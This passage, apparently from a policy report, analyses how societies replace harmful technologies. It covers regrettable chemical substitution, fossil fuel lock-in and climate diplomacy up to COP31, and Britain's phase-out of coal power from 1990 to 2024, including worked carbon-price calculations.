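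Metal cleaning is one example. When regulators restricted some chlorinated solvents, many small firms switched to solvents with similar toxicity. A Massachusetts institute instead asked how to get grease off metal parts, and found that firms could use ultrasound or water-based cleaners, or cut the metal in ways that left nothing to clean off.

Governments can also restrict a whole class of chemicals, as the European agency proposes for bisphenols. This removes the incentive to switch to a closely related chemical that is still legal. But chemicals in the same class can differ a lot, so banning them all may remove a useful one. The Kigali Amendment avoids much of this problem by limiting the group's total and giving the most weight to the gases with the strongest warming effect. Its list covers only HFCs, however, so it does not limit HFO-1234yf.

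The third remedy is to treat a replacement as temporary and set dates for reviewing it. Members of the Montreal Protocol did this with HCFCs. In 1992 they gave industrial countries until 2030 to stop using them, and in 2007 they moved the main deadline to 2020. Andersen and colleagues credit the change to a 2007 paper on the treaty's climate benefits. Companies that had invested in HCFCs at least knew from 1992 that the market would end. HFOs have no phase-out date and, according to the University of Bristol, no global agreement monitors or controls their production.

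### The cost of waiting for a proven substitute

Governments could avoid many bad replacements if they banned nothing until someone proved that a safe alternative exists, but the known harm would continue in the meantime. Sweetman (2020) points out in *Can We Avoid Regrettable Substitution?* that collecting enough data can be slow and expensive. The rule would also suit incumbents. Andersen and colleagues report that refrigeration and air-conditioning companies claimed from 1976 to 1988 that alternatives to CFCs were unsafe or unavailable.

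Suppose a harmless refrigerant is five years away. Using CFC-12 until then would mean five more years of damage to the ozone layer. HCFC-22, used in the same amounts, would take about 90 years to do as much damage. Waiting would make sense only if switching to HCFC-22 delayed the harmless refrigerant by most of a century, or if converting equipment twice cost more than the damage prevented by the early switch.

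By contrast, a replacement that does 90% as much harm would match those five years of damage after about five years and seven months, so delaying the harmless product by only seven months would cancel the benefit. Such a delay is easy to imagine once companies have paid for new equipment and want to get their money back.

Governments can also start comparing alternatives before they impose a ban. The Government of Canada's *Examining opportunities to support the transition to safer chemicals in Canada* recommends signalling early that a chemical is under suspicion, then imposing firm restrictions tied to an evaluation of the alternatives. Based on European and American experience, it still calls regulation the main driver of substitution, so the early signal probably works only if companies expect a restriction to follow.

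## Fossil fuels and climate policy since 1988

Climate change became a political issue in 1988. That summer the scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that human activity was already warming the planet. The same year, two UN agencies created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to review the evidence. Governments signed a framework treaty in 1992, agreed on the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, and in 2015 adopted the Paris Agreement, which lets each country choose its own target. They did not agree to "transition away" from fossil fuels until a UN conference in Dubai in 2023.

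For most of this period clean energy cost far more than coal, oil or gas, and now it often costs less. This makes fossil fuels a useful test of the substitutes argument. If the price of substitutes were the main obstacle, fossil fuel use should have started to fall once clean energy became cheap.

### Why they were harder to replace than CFCs

Fossil fuels supply about 80% of the world's energy, as Parson notes in Legal Planet. That figure somewhat overstates the task of replacing them, because it includes the energy that engines and power stations waste as heat. A petrol engine turns perhaps a quarter of its fuel's energy into motion, while an electric motor uses most of the energy it receives, so replacing 100 units of petrol takes far fewer than 100 units of electricity.

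People burn fossil fuels to generate power, heat buildings, make steel and cement, and move cars, ships and aircraft. They also turn them into plastics and fertiliser. Each use needs its own replacement, and few of the replacements work with existing equipment. A hairspray company could put a different gas in the can, but a driver who gives up petrol needs another car and somewhere to charge it.

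Fossil fuel producers also have more to lose than CFC producers did. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and DuPont expected to sell the replacements. A coal-mining company or an oil-exporting state usually has no comparable business to move into. Governments of countries that import fuel can also depend on it for revenue, according to Colombia and the Netherlands' *Co-host takeaways on the First Conference on Transitioning Away from Fossil Fuels* (2026).

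### Carbon lock-in

The economist Brian Arthur argued that a technology that gets ahead tends to stay ahead because of increasing returns, meaning that it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Foxon (2002), in *Technological and institutional ‘lock-in’ as a barrier to sustainable innovation*, summarises the four kinds that Arthur identified. Firms spread their fixed costs over more units. They learn to make the product better and more cheaply. Buyers and producers become confident that it will last. The product also becomes more useful when others have it too, as petrol cars did when filling stations spread.

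Suppose power from an old technology costs $60 a unit and power from a new one costs $100, but the new one gets 20% cheaper each time its total output doubles. After three doublings it would cost about $51, less than the old one. But hardly anyone buys it at $100, so the doublings don't happen unless somebody pays extra for the early units.

Coal and oil were cheap, compact and easy to store, so they would probably have won without any luck. That makes them a poor fit for one of Arthur's models, in which small, essentially random differences in early sales grow until one technology takes the whole market. Increasing returns do more to explain why fossil fuels stayed ahead after people understood the damage than why they won in the first place.

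Gregory Unruh applied the idea to whole energy systems and called the result carbon lock-in. He argued that technologies and institutions develop together and reinforce each other. For example, regulators wanted to meet rising electricity demand at the lowest unit price, which encouraged companies to build more gas-fired power stations. Foxon adds that small generators in Britain faced higher connection charges than large ones. He also cites the political scientist Paul Pierson, who argued that people with the power to set rules may use it to increase that power.

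Lock-in explains why energy systems stay the same better than it explains why they change. In 2002, Foxon described British support for renewables as too weak to overcome lock-in, yet Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024.

### Committed emissions and stranded assets

Researchers can estimate committed emissions, the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will emit if its owners keep using it normally until it wears out. A coal power station that emits 5 million tonnes a year and has 25 years left has committed emissions of 125 million tonnes. The total for all the world's power stations, factories, vehicles and boilers assumes that nobody builds anything new.

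In 2022 the IPCC put this total at 660 billion tonnes from 2018 onward (range 460 to 890 billion), mostly from the power sector. The world has since emitted roughly 330 billion tonnes from fossil fuels. Even if all of that came from equipment that existed in 2018, that equipment would still have about 330 billion tonnes left to emit on the central estimate. The remaining budget for keeping warming to 1.5°C is 150 billion tonnes, according to Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Meeting that limit without overshooting it would therefore mean closing a lot of equipment early or capturing its emissions.

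Closing a power station early is expensive for its owner. Suppose a station costs $1 billion and should last 40 years. If the owner writes off the cost evenly (straight-line depreciation), the station's value in the accounts falls by $25 million a year. Closing it after 15 years would leave a stranded asset of $625 million, and closing it after 30 years would leave one of $250 million. An owner who knew from the start that the station would close after 25 years could write off $40 million a year and have no value left to write off at closure, but the station would have to earn more each year.

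Book value is only a rough guide to what the owner would lose if the station closed. A station that can't compete is already worth less than its book value, and one with a profitable long-term contract may be worth more. For society, the $1 billion is spent whether or not the station closes, so the decision should depend on whether its future electricity is worth the fuel, the upkeep and the damage it causes. The owner will still fight closure to avoid losing the $625 million, or ask for compensation.

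### Free-riding, opposition and who pays

Dependence on fossil fuels is one explanation for slow progress. Another is free-riding, in which each country waits for others to act, as in Barrett's theory. This was a serious problem while cuts were expensive, and Sunstein's estimates for Kyoto reflect it. But free-riding can't explain why governments subsidise fossil fuels, since ending a subsidy saves a government money whatever other countries do. Colombia and the Netherlands report that participants at an April 2026 conference in Santa Marta, Colombia, said such subsidies keep fossil fuels artificially competitive.

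Free-riding is also hard to separate from dependence on fossil fuels. In Barrett's model, countries cut emissions without a treaty once doing so is cheap enough. China added about 440 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025, close to two-thirds of the world total, without a treaty requiring it.

Another explanation is organised opposition by producers. The clearest evidence comes from the UN talks, where oil exporters have repeatedly blocked references to fossil fuels. The United States has also rolled back the Inflation Reduction Act, its main law subsidising clean energy, when solar and wind were already cheap. A lack of affordable substitutes can't explain that decision. The fossil fuel industry's influence might explain it, but so might party politics or the cost of the subsidies.

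The third is conflict over who pays, and interest rates account for part of it. Almost all the cost of a solar farm comes at the start, so the owner has to borrow most of it. At the 2025 world average, a kilowatt of solar capacity costs $667 and produces about 1,400 kilowatt-hours a year. Spread over 25 years at 5% interest, that comes to $34 per megawatt-hour before running costs. At 12% it comes to $61. High interest rates add less to the cost of a gas plant, because it costs less to build for the power it produces and its owner buys the fuel as it is needed. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), attributes about 56% of the variation in financing costs to national economic conditions and 24% to technology. Solar panels that are an affordable substitute in Germany can therefore be an expensive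 one in a poor country with a weak credit rating.

### The fall in clean-energy prices

The usual measure of the cost of power is the levelised cost, the cost of building and running a plant divided by the electricity it will produce, with future amounts discounted. Dardour and colleagues report these world averages in 2025 dollars. The 2010 figures are calculated from the percentages.

| | 2010 | 2025 | Fall |
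|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, per megawatt-hour | About $400 | $44 | 89% |
| Onshore wind, per megawatt-hour | About $114 | $33 | 71% |
| Offshore wind, per megawatt-hour | About $210 | $78 | 63% |
| Four-hour grid battery, per kilowatt-hour of storage | About $2,800 | $140 | About 95% |

More than 90% of the large renewable projects completed in 2025 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuelled alternative. Excluding China, where costs are lower, solar averages $55 per megawatt-hour and onshore wind $51.

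Levelised cost also values power at noon and midnight equally, which favours solar. IRENA estimates that solar with enough batteries to supply power around the clock costs between $54 and $82 per MWh in sunny regions, compared with $70 to $85 for new coal power in China (pv magazine, *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA*, 2026). In 2020, solar with batteries cost more than $100. New gas power still costs only $50 to $60 where gas is cheap, so round-the-clock solar is not always cheaper. But a turbine shortage, partly due to demand from data centres, has roughly doubled the cost of building gas plants.

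Policy helped bring the prices down. From 2000, Germany guaranteed solar power producers high prices, which paid for the expensive early units, and other governments offered similar support. Dardour and colleagues attribute the decline until about 2021 to growing experience and lower perceived risk. The price of solar panels fell by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese manufacturers had built so many factories.

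This supports Dugoua's view that policy can produce substitutes, although the kind of policy was different. The Montreal Protocol restricted the old product, and companies paid for most of the research. With solar and wind, governments mostly subsidised the new product and left the old one on sale. That created less opposition, but it gave the owners of coal plants little reason to close them.

### Replacing fossil fuels or adding to them

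World electricity demand rose by 75% between 2005 and 2025, and fossil-fuelled generation rose by about 50%. Some critics conclude that renewables have only added to the energy supply. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil, quoted in *What if the world hadn't built wind and solar?* (Hausfather, 2026), says renewables are joining fossil fuels without replacing them.

Hausfather, a climate scientist, replies that the right comparison is with a world that had not built wind and solar. He held each country's wind and solar output at its 2005 level and filled the gap with that country's own mix of coal, gas and oil. In that scenario, power emissions in 2025 were 16.9 billion tonnes, 28% higher than the actual 13.2 billion. Over the whole period, wind and solar avoided about 23 billion tonnes, with a range from 15 billion if they displaced gas to 30 billion if they displaced coal.

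Hausfather's method assumes that people would have used just as much electricity without wind and solar. Where these made power cheaper, people may have used more of it, so the estimate may be a little high, but only a very large increase in use would cancel it. He also cites a 2024 study by Brantley Liddle, which found that each unit of wind and solar power displaced about one unit from fossil fuels.

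Renewables prevented a larger increase in fossil fuel use, but most existing plants kept running, partly because their owners had already paid to build them. A substitute cheap enough to stop new coal stations can still cost more than running old ones. Suppose an old coal station in China costs $30 per megawatt-hour to fuel and maintain (an invented figure). New solar at $36 is much cheaper than a new coal station, but it costs more than keeping the old one open. If the old station emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a carbon price of $10 a tonne would raise its cost to $39 and make solar cheaper. Replacing it with round-the-clock solar at $54 would take a carbon price of about $27.

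The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that in many regions most new infrastructure is already clean, and that the remaining problem is closing existing plants, especially coal power stations in Asia. Many of those stations are less than 20 years old.

In 2025 the growth of clean power caught up with the growth in electricity demand. Wind and solar met 99% of the increase, and fossil-fuelled generation fell by 0.2%, according to figures from the think tank Ember reported in *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for 'first time ever'* (Lempriere, 2026). Fossil-fuelled generation had fallen before, but only because of recessions and other shocks.

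After this fall, fossil-fuelled generation will probably rise again in 2026. Xinhua's *Global electricity demand to accelerate as renewables become largest electricity source* (2026) reports International Energy Agency forecasts that demand will grow by 3.6%, or about 1,030 terawatt-hours, and renewable output by a little over 8%, or roughly 750 to 800 terawatt-hours. Nuclear power is unlikely to fill the whole gap.

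Most of the growth in demand is in developing countries, so new renewables in rich countries have been more likely to replace existing plants. Ember's *European Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that wind and solar generated more power than fossil fuels in the European Union in 2025. India is an intermediate case. Its power-sector emissions did not grow between the first halves of 2024 and 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *India’s power-sector emissions flat for two years due to clean-energy surge* (2026).

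Transport is at an earlier stage. Ember estimates that electric vehicles displaced 1.8 million barrels of oil a day in 2025, less than 2% of world consumption. Electric vehicles sold that year accounted for 0.5 million of those barrels.

Renewables meet nearly all new demand for electricity, but electricity is only part of energy use. Clean electricity met about 40% of the growth in energy demand in 2025, according to the Energy Transitions Commission. People often confuse electricity with energy. For example, the hosts of the Santa Marta conference wrote that renewables meet nearly all new energy demand.

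The Energy Transitions Commission also estimates that clean electricity could eliminate around 60% of world emissions at little or no extra cost, mainly in power and road transport. The other 40%, from aviation, shipping, industrial heat and farming, mostly still needs more expensive solutions. Progress has been fastest in the first group, which is consistent with the substitutes argument. But many power stations and cars still burn fossil fuels, so cheap substitutes are evidently not enough for a quick switch.

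### Whether climate policy has stalled

Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement will probably fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. The projection ranges from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). Projections for each fuel and for some large emitters are:

| | Change in fossil emissions, 2026 |
|---|---|
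| Oil | −1.9% |
| Natural gas | −0.3% |
| Coal | +0.6% |
| China | −0.9% |
| United States | −1.3% |
| European Union | −1.5% |
| India | +4.4% |

The drop in oil use is largely due to the war with Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil tankers, and raised prices. *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026* (Myllyvirta, 2026) reports that the country's emissions fell by 1% in the second quarter as oil use dropped. Some of this demand will probably return when supplies do. Glen Peters, a researcher with the Global Carbon Project, says a one-year drop "is not a peak unless it is driven by structural change".

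The longer trend is better evidence. Carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation and other land use, grew by an average of 0.3% a year between 2016 and 2025, compared with 1.7% in the previous decade. The growth of solar, wind and electric vehicles now prevents around two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. Even so, total emissions will probably reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026 because of fires and forest damage in South-East Asia.

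It is therefore too strong to say that the change in energy use has stalled, though emissions have not yet begun a lasting decline. Even steady emissions mean continued warming, because much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries. UNEP's latest assessment, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies. According to the assessment, greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035 to keep overshoot of 1.5°C as small as possible. Countries' newest pledges would reduce them by 11–15%.

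### Parson's proposal

In April 2026 Parson proposed phasing out fossil fuels on the model of the Montreal Protocol. He argues that fossil fuel companies have fought climate policy for 40 years because they believed that fighting could keep them in business indefinitely. He thinks a believable end date changed the incentives of companies that used CFCs and would do the same for fossil fuel companies.

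He would start with a club of willing countries, since a universal process gives every opponent a veto. The club would limit fossil fuel production and use rather than "net" emissions, which countries can reduce on paper by promising to remove carbon dioxide later. The limits would start near current levels and tighten in stages to zero. Members would adjust the schedule as they learned more, and near the end would allow temporary exemptions for essential uses. Anyone who wanted to keep using fossil fuels would then have to justify it, whereas today the people calling for a phase-out have to prove that it is feasible and cheap.

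Cutting production and use together deals with a problem that most clubs would have. If members cut only their use, the world price falls and other countries burn more. If they cut only production, the price rises and other countries produce more. Suppose a club uses 30 units of fuel and produces 20, so it imports 10. If it cuts both use and production by 10 units, it still imports 10 and the outside market is unaffected. If it halves both, it imports only 5, and other countries can buy the 5 units it no longer imports at a lower price. The relative size of the two cuts therefore matters as well as their timing.

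The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in only a small group of chemicals and the goods that used them. Companies use fossil fuels to make or transport nearly everything, so similar restrictions on fossil fuels would affect most trade. The EU's charge on the carbon emitted in making some imports is a limited version, and many developing countries already object to it.

A second weakness is that exemptions would be far larger. Asthma inhalers used very little of the world's CFCs, but uses of fossil fuels that have no cheap alternative account for roughly 40% of emissions. Many industries would therefore press for an exemption test as loose as the one for methyl bromide.

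The threat also has to be believable. CFC makers expected regulation from the American government, which controlled a large part of their market. Fossil fuel companies have watched governments miss climate targets for decades, and a club without the United States or China might not worry them much. Parson's best reply is that users matter as well as producers. Carmakers and power companies can make money without fossil fuels, and many have already invested in it. If a large enough group of countries set an end date, those companies would have a reason to defend it, as American refiners came to defend the lead limits.

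Small island states and Pakistan are calling for a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty. Banerjee (2025), in *Montreal Protocol*, suggests adding a fund like the ozone treaty's. She concedes that fossil fuels are the harder problem and that a new treaty could not copy everything that worked for ozone.

### Santa Marta and Antalya

Parson addressed his proposal to the Santa Marta conference, which Colombia and the Netherlands hosted from 24 to 29 April 2026. The 57 countries that attended accounted for about 30% of world energy demand and 20% of supply, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Transitioning away from fossil fuels conference concludes with 5 key deliverables* (2026). They included major producers such as Canada, Norway, Brazil and Nigeria, but not China, the United States, India, Russia or Saudi Arabia.

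The participants did not adopt anything like his limits. The hosts say the conference was meant to carry out existing goals, not set new ones. It led to a scientific panel, a coordination group and three working groups, which cover national plans, finance, and cooperation between countries that produce fuel and those that buy it. Participants also discussed obstacles to closing mines and oilfields, including public debt and weak public support when nobody can say what will replace the jobs. A second conference will follow in 2027.

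In November, the COP31 UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended without an overall political agreement for the first time since 2009. Oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, joined by Russia, blocked any mention of fossil fuels in the main text, according to the European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). More than 130 parties, including the EU and Britain, refused to accept a text that didn't mention fossil fuels.

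Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. They write for the Third World Network, which reports on the talks from the perspective of developing countries. They dispute the figure of 130 and say negotiating groups representing more than 100 developing countries did not support the EU's demand for a reference to a voluntary "roadmap" away from fossil fuels. The treaty has fewer than 200 parties, so the two counts must overlap, probably because some countries disagreed with their own groups.

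On their account, many developing countries would have accepted the text despite thinking it weak on finance. One negotiator called the EU hypocritical for demanding a phase-out while buying African gas. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) adds that many developing countries criticised the failure to decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adapting to climate change.

The outcome supports Parson's case against universal talks, since a few exporters could block a text that many others wanted. But a smaller club of countries would not settle the dispute over who will pay, which the countries with the fastest-growing demand for energy have the most reason to raise.

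Some progress came outside the formal agreement. Around 80 countries pledged that by 2035 electricity would supply 35% of the energy consumers use. The pledge does not require the electricity to be clean, so a country could help meet it with coal power.

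## How Britain stopped burning coal for power, 1990 to 2024

Britain has closed all of its coal power stations, which most countries have not done even though wind and solar power are cheap. The last one, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, shut on 30 September 2024, 142 years after the world's first coal-fired power station opened in London. British stations burned 4.6 billion tonnes of coal over that time, according to *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal* (Lempriere, Evans and colleagues, 2024).

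Coal supplied more than 90% of Britain's electricity until 1957, according to McGarry's official history, *UK Electricity capacity and generation by fuel between 1920 and 2020* (2023). Its share was 66% in 1991, according to Wilson and Staffell's *Rapid fuel switching from coal to natural gas through effective carbon pricing* (2018). The Christian Science Monitor's *The end of an era* gives about 80% for 1990. That looks too high, because coal's share would have had to fall about 14 points in a year, before the first large modern gas station opened in 1992.

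| Year | Coal's share of electricity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 66% | Wilson and Staffell |
| 1999 | 34% | Wilson and Staffell |
| 2012 | 39% | The Christian Science Monitor |
| 2016 | 9% | Wilson and Staffell |
| 2020 | 1.8% | McGarry |
| 2023 | 1% | The Christian Science Monitor |
| From October 2024 | 0 | |

Coal's share halved in the 1990s, recovered a little, and then collapsed in four years. The two declines had different causes.

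### The dash for gas

The government privatised the electricity industry in 1990, and the new companies wanted power stations that were cheap and quick to build. They chose combined-cycle gas turbines, which burn gas in one turbine and use the waste heat to make steam for another. Gas from the North Sea was plentiful and its wholesale price was falling. High interest rates also favoured gas, because coal and nuclear stations took longer to build. According to McGarry, gas went from 1.1% of generation in 1990 to 39.3% in 2000. Wilson and Staffell note that none of this had to do with carbon emissions.

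By 2012 Britain already had enough gas-fired power stations to replace much of its coal power, but it left a lot of that capacity idle because coal was cheaper to burn. Between 2009 and 2012 the price of gas roughly doubled, while the price of coal rose by less than half. Gas stations cut their output by about 45% and coal stations raised theirs by about as much, according to data in *How Effective Is Carbon Pricing?* (Abrell, Kosch and Rausch, 2021).

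### Air-pollution rules and old stations

A 2001 European directive limited local air pollution from large power stations. Owners had until 2004 to choose between meeting the limits from 2008 and opting out. A station that opted out could run for up to 20,000 hours between the start of 2008 and the end of 2015, less than 30% of the time, and then had to close.

Opting out made sense for owners of old stations who didn't want to pay for new filters, and Britain had many old stations. Leroutier (2021) reports in *Carbon Pricing and Power Sector Decarbonisation* that Britain had more opted-out capacity per person than any other EU country. About half of Britain's coal capacity closed in the five years to 2017, which Wilson and Staffell attribute partly to this directive and a stricter one that followed. As with American smog rules and leaded petrol, measures against one kind of pollution helped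 to reduce another.

### How a carbon price changes which station runs

Since 2005 British power stations had needed a permit, which they could buy on the EU's carbon market, for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted. By 2013 a permit cost only about €5. The government wanted a higher and steadier price, so in April 2013 it introduced a carbon price floor, using a tax called Carbon Price Support that was added to the permit price. The tax began at about £5 a tonne and reached £18 in 2015. The government had planned for the permit price and tax together to reach £30 by 2020 and £70 by 2030, but in 2014 it capped the tax at £18 after businesses that use a lot of energy complained.

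Grid operators generally call on the stations with the lowest running costs first. The average British coal station turned 38% of the energy in its fuel into electricity, and the average gas-fired station turned 51%. In 2016 coal cost €8.12 per megawatt-hour of heat, or about €21 per megawatt-hour of electricity. Gas cost €14.38 per megawatt-hour of heat, or about €28 per megawatt-hour of electricity. Without a carbon price, the coal station would have run first.

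But for each megawatt-hour, the coal station emitted 0.89 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the gas station 0.40. Each euro on the carbon price therefore added 89 cents to the cost of coal power and 40 cents to that of gas power, narrowing the gap by 49 cents. The gap in 2016 was €6.83, so gas power became cheaper than coal power above a carbon price of about €14 a tonne. The table repeats the calculation for 2013, using averages from Abrell and colleagues and leaving out maintenance.

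| Running cost per megawatt-hour | Coal, 2013 | Gas, 2013 | Coal, 2016 | Gas, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel only | €24.4 | €53.6 | €21.4 | €28.2 |
| With EU permits | €28.7 | €55.5 | €26.0 | €30.3 |
| With EU permits and the British tax | €33.9 | €57.9 | €45.3 | €38.9 |

In 2013, gas plants would have run ahead of coal plants only at a carbon price of about €60 a tonne. Wilson and Staffell's estimates are similar, at £50 for 2013 and £16 for 2016.

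The switch needed both cheaper gas and a higher tax. If the government had charged the 2016 carbon price in 2013, coal would still have been about €16 cheaper than gas. If it had kept the 2013 carbon price in 2016, coal would have been less than €2 cheaper.

Gas-fired power stations needed different carbon prices to undercut coal. In 2016 Pembroke, a new gas station with an efficiency of 60%, could undercut the average coal station at a carbon price of about €5. Rye House, with an efficiency of 43%, needed about €28, slightly more than the actual price of €27. A gradually rising carbon price would therefore let gas stations undercut coal a few at a time.

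In 2016, coal output fell by 46 terawatt-hours and gas output rose by 43, while renewable output hardly changed. The switch from coal to gas amounted to about 15% of British generation, and emissions from power stations fell by 25 million tonnes. Wilson and Staffell roughly estimate that the carbon price floor added 0.7 pence per kilowatt-hour, or about 5%, to retail electricity prices that year.

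### How much the tax contributed

Wilson and Staffell believe the carbon price was the main cause of the switch in 2015 and 2016. They show that the timing and prices are consistent with this, but they don't estimate what would have happened without the tax. Two other studies do, and their results differ widely.

Abrell and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on the hourly output of British coal and gas stations from 2009 to 2016. Changes in fuel prices affect a station's costs in the same way as a carbon tax, so the researchers could use the stations' responses to those changes to predict output with and without the tax. They concluded that the tax cut emissions by 6.2% between 2013 and 2016, at an average cost of about €18 a tonne. They regard the 6.2% as a lower bound because the model takes the closures of coal stations as given and so omits any effect of the tax on closures.

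Leroutier used a synthetic control, the method Dugoua applied to CFC patents. The comparison was a blend of five European countries, about half Ireland and a quarter Slovakia, weighted to match Britain's power-sector emissions per person before 2013. After 2013 British emissions fell well below the blend's. Leroutier estimates that the tax cut emissions by an average of 20.5% to 26% a year from 2013 to 2017, or 143 to 191 million tonnes in total. The lower figure leaves out coal units that switched to wood, other British policies, and possible effects of the tax on the comparison countries.

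The two studies mostly agree about stations that stayed open. For 2013 to 2016, Leroutier attributes only about 14.5 million tonnes to them, compared with 26 million in an earlier version of the Abrell study. Most of the difference comes from stations that closed, where the tax's role is harder to establish.

Some evidence suggests that the carbon tax mattered. Leroutier cites research finding that as many as 60% of the stations that had opted out of the European rules kept operating after 2015, while emissions from those in Britain fell sharply once the tax began. The owners of Longannet in Scotland, which closed in 2016, blamed carbon taxes and high charges for using the grid.

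But most British coal stations were near the end of their lives, so the tax may have brought many closures forward by only a few years. Leroutier's estimate also counts new coal stations that opened in the comparison countries but not in Britain, including three in the Netherlands in 2015. Britain had refused since 2009 to approve coal stations without carbon capture, so it probably wouldn't have opened any even without the tax. In the statistical test, Britain's emissions departed further from its blend than any of the 13 other countries' emissions did from theirs, but this is limited evidence because a randomly chosen country would come first one time in 14.

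The true effect is probably between the two estimates. Even the lower estimate is substantial for a tax that Britain could introduce without building anything.

### Wind, solar and falling demand

Gas was the main replacement for coal in 2016, but its share of British electricity fell from 46% in 2010 to 35.7% in 2020. Over the decade as a whole, renewables and lower demand made up for most of the drop in coal power.

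Wind, solar, wave and hydro capacity rose from 7 gigawatts in 2010 to 41 in 2020, when these sources supplied 30.5% of generation. Wilson and Staffell say the carbon price failed to bring about new low-carbon generation, which still depended on other financial support.

McGarry's figures imply that total generation fell from about 382 terawatt-hours in 2010 to about 308 in 2020. That drop of 74 terawatt-hours was equivalent to most of coal's output, which had been a little over 100. Part of the drop was temporary or reflected generation that had moved abroad, because the pandemic lowered demand in 2020 and Britain was importing more power. But demand had been falling for years, which Carbon Brief's *UK’s electricity was cleanest ever in 2024* attributes to more efficient appliances and the decline of heavy industry. Britain therefore didn't have to build new clean power just to keep its coal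 use level, as a country with growing demand does.

### A closing date for coal

In November 2015 the energy secretary, Amber Rudd, announced that all coal stations without carbon capture would close by 2025. In 2021 the government brought the date forward to October 2024, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *From pioneer of coal-fired electricity to harnessing the power of the wind*. The pledge came after the air-pollution rules, the tax and many of the closures, so it can't have caused most of the decline. E3G's *Insights from the UK coal phase out experience* describes a mixture of market forces and regulations that were "not pre-planned".

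The legal end date was still useful because it prevented a lasting return to coal. Wilson and Staffell warned that the switch to gas could reverse for as long as coal stations remained available. If gas had returned to its 2013 price, for example, coal would have been cheaper again even with the full tax. The end date also gave owners a reason not to spend money keeping stations open in case that happened.

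The government did not pay owners to close, because the stations became unprofitable before the deadline, according to REGlobal's *UK's transition from coal to clean energy*. Coal stations could still earn public payments for being available when the grid was short of power, and two received subsidies to convert to wood.

By 2024, few people had much to lose from the closure of Ratcliffe, Britain's last coal-fired power station. It had opened 57 years earlier, in 1967, so its owner had long since had the chance to recover the cost of building it. It employed 170 people, many of whom stayed on for two years of decommissioning, according to City A.M.'s *Britain’s last coal-fired power station set to close in landmark moment*.

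### What happened to the coalfields

Coal miners would have had the most reason to resist the phase-out, but most had lost their jobs long before it. British coal mines employed more than 200,000 people in 1980. About nine in ten of those jobs had gone by the mid-1990s, and the last deep mine, Kellingley in Yorkshire, closed in December 2015. By then, power stations were burning mostly imported coal.

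Coal mining declined because many pits were unprofitable, imported coal was cheaper, and the government was determined to stop subsidising the industry. Climate policy had almost nothing to do with it. Miners went on strike for a year in 1984–85 to stop the closures and lost. In McGarry's figures, coal generation fell below its usual level during the strike and oil generation rose. The miners were in a much weaker position because the country could maintain its electricity supply without most of them.

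Gas was partly responsible for the pit closures that followed. In October 1992 the government announced that 31 of the 50 remaining pits would close, with the loss of about 30,000 jobs, largely because the privatised power companies were going to buy less coal. After large protests it delayed some of the closures, but most of the pits had closed within a few years.

Miners received redundancy payments, and public agencies later spent money on clearing sites and attracting employers. But many mining towns had been built around a single pit, and new jobs came slowly and often paid less. Large numbers of former miners ended up on sickness or disability benefits, partly because the work had damaged their health and partly because there was no other work nearby. This kept them out of the unemployment figures, which therefore understated the damage. Decades later, many former coalfields still had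 fewer jobs relative to their population and worse health than the country as a whole.

The last stage of Britain's move away from coal was easy because mining communities had already suffered most of the harm. A government that had to close its mines and power stations at the same time would face much more opposition.

### What replaced coal

| Source | Share of UK generation, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Gas | 35.7% |
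| Wind, solar, wave and hydro | 30.5% |
| Nuclear | 14.9% |
| Coal | 1.8% |
| Everything else, mainly wood, other plant material and waste | About 17% |

Together these changes cut power-sector emissions by three-quarters in 12 years, according to *The UK's journey to a coal power phase-out* (Mayo, 2024).

Gas is a clear improvement on coal, though far from clean. A modern gas power station emits about 40% as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity as a coal one. Gas also leaks on its way to the station, and its main ingredient, methane, is a powerful greenhouse gas. Wilson and Staffell say that leaks could add 25% to the warming effect of power from shale gas, bringing it to about half that of coal. The larger risk is that a country switches to gas and goes no further, especially if it builds new gas power stations whose owners want to run them for decades.

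Gas is now the main fuel taxed under Carbon Price Support, and ending the tax can no longer bring back the coal stations. The government has proposed ending it in 2028, and Energy UK's *The importance of carbon pricing to the UK* (2026) supports waiting until then so that Britain can first link its carbon market to the EU's.

Wood is more controversial. Drax in Yorkshire, the country's largest power station, converted three of its six units from coal to wood pellets between 2013 and 2016, and most of the pellets come from North America. Burning wood releases at least as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity as burning coal. The EU's carbon market counted these emissions as zero, on the reasoning that growing trees reabsorb the carbon. Net emissions can be roughly zero for sawmill waste that would soon have rotted anyway. But if a pellet company cuts down mature trees, their replacements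 may take many decades to absorb as much carbon. Critics also object to the loss of wildlife habitat and to dust and fumes from pellet mills.

Leroutier estimates that the carbon tax avoided 191 million tonnes of emissions, or 164 million without the conversions from coal to wood at Drax and a smaller station, Lynemouth. Whether the conversions behind that difference of about 27 million tonnes reduced emissions at all depends mostly on where the wood came from.

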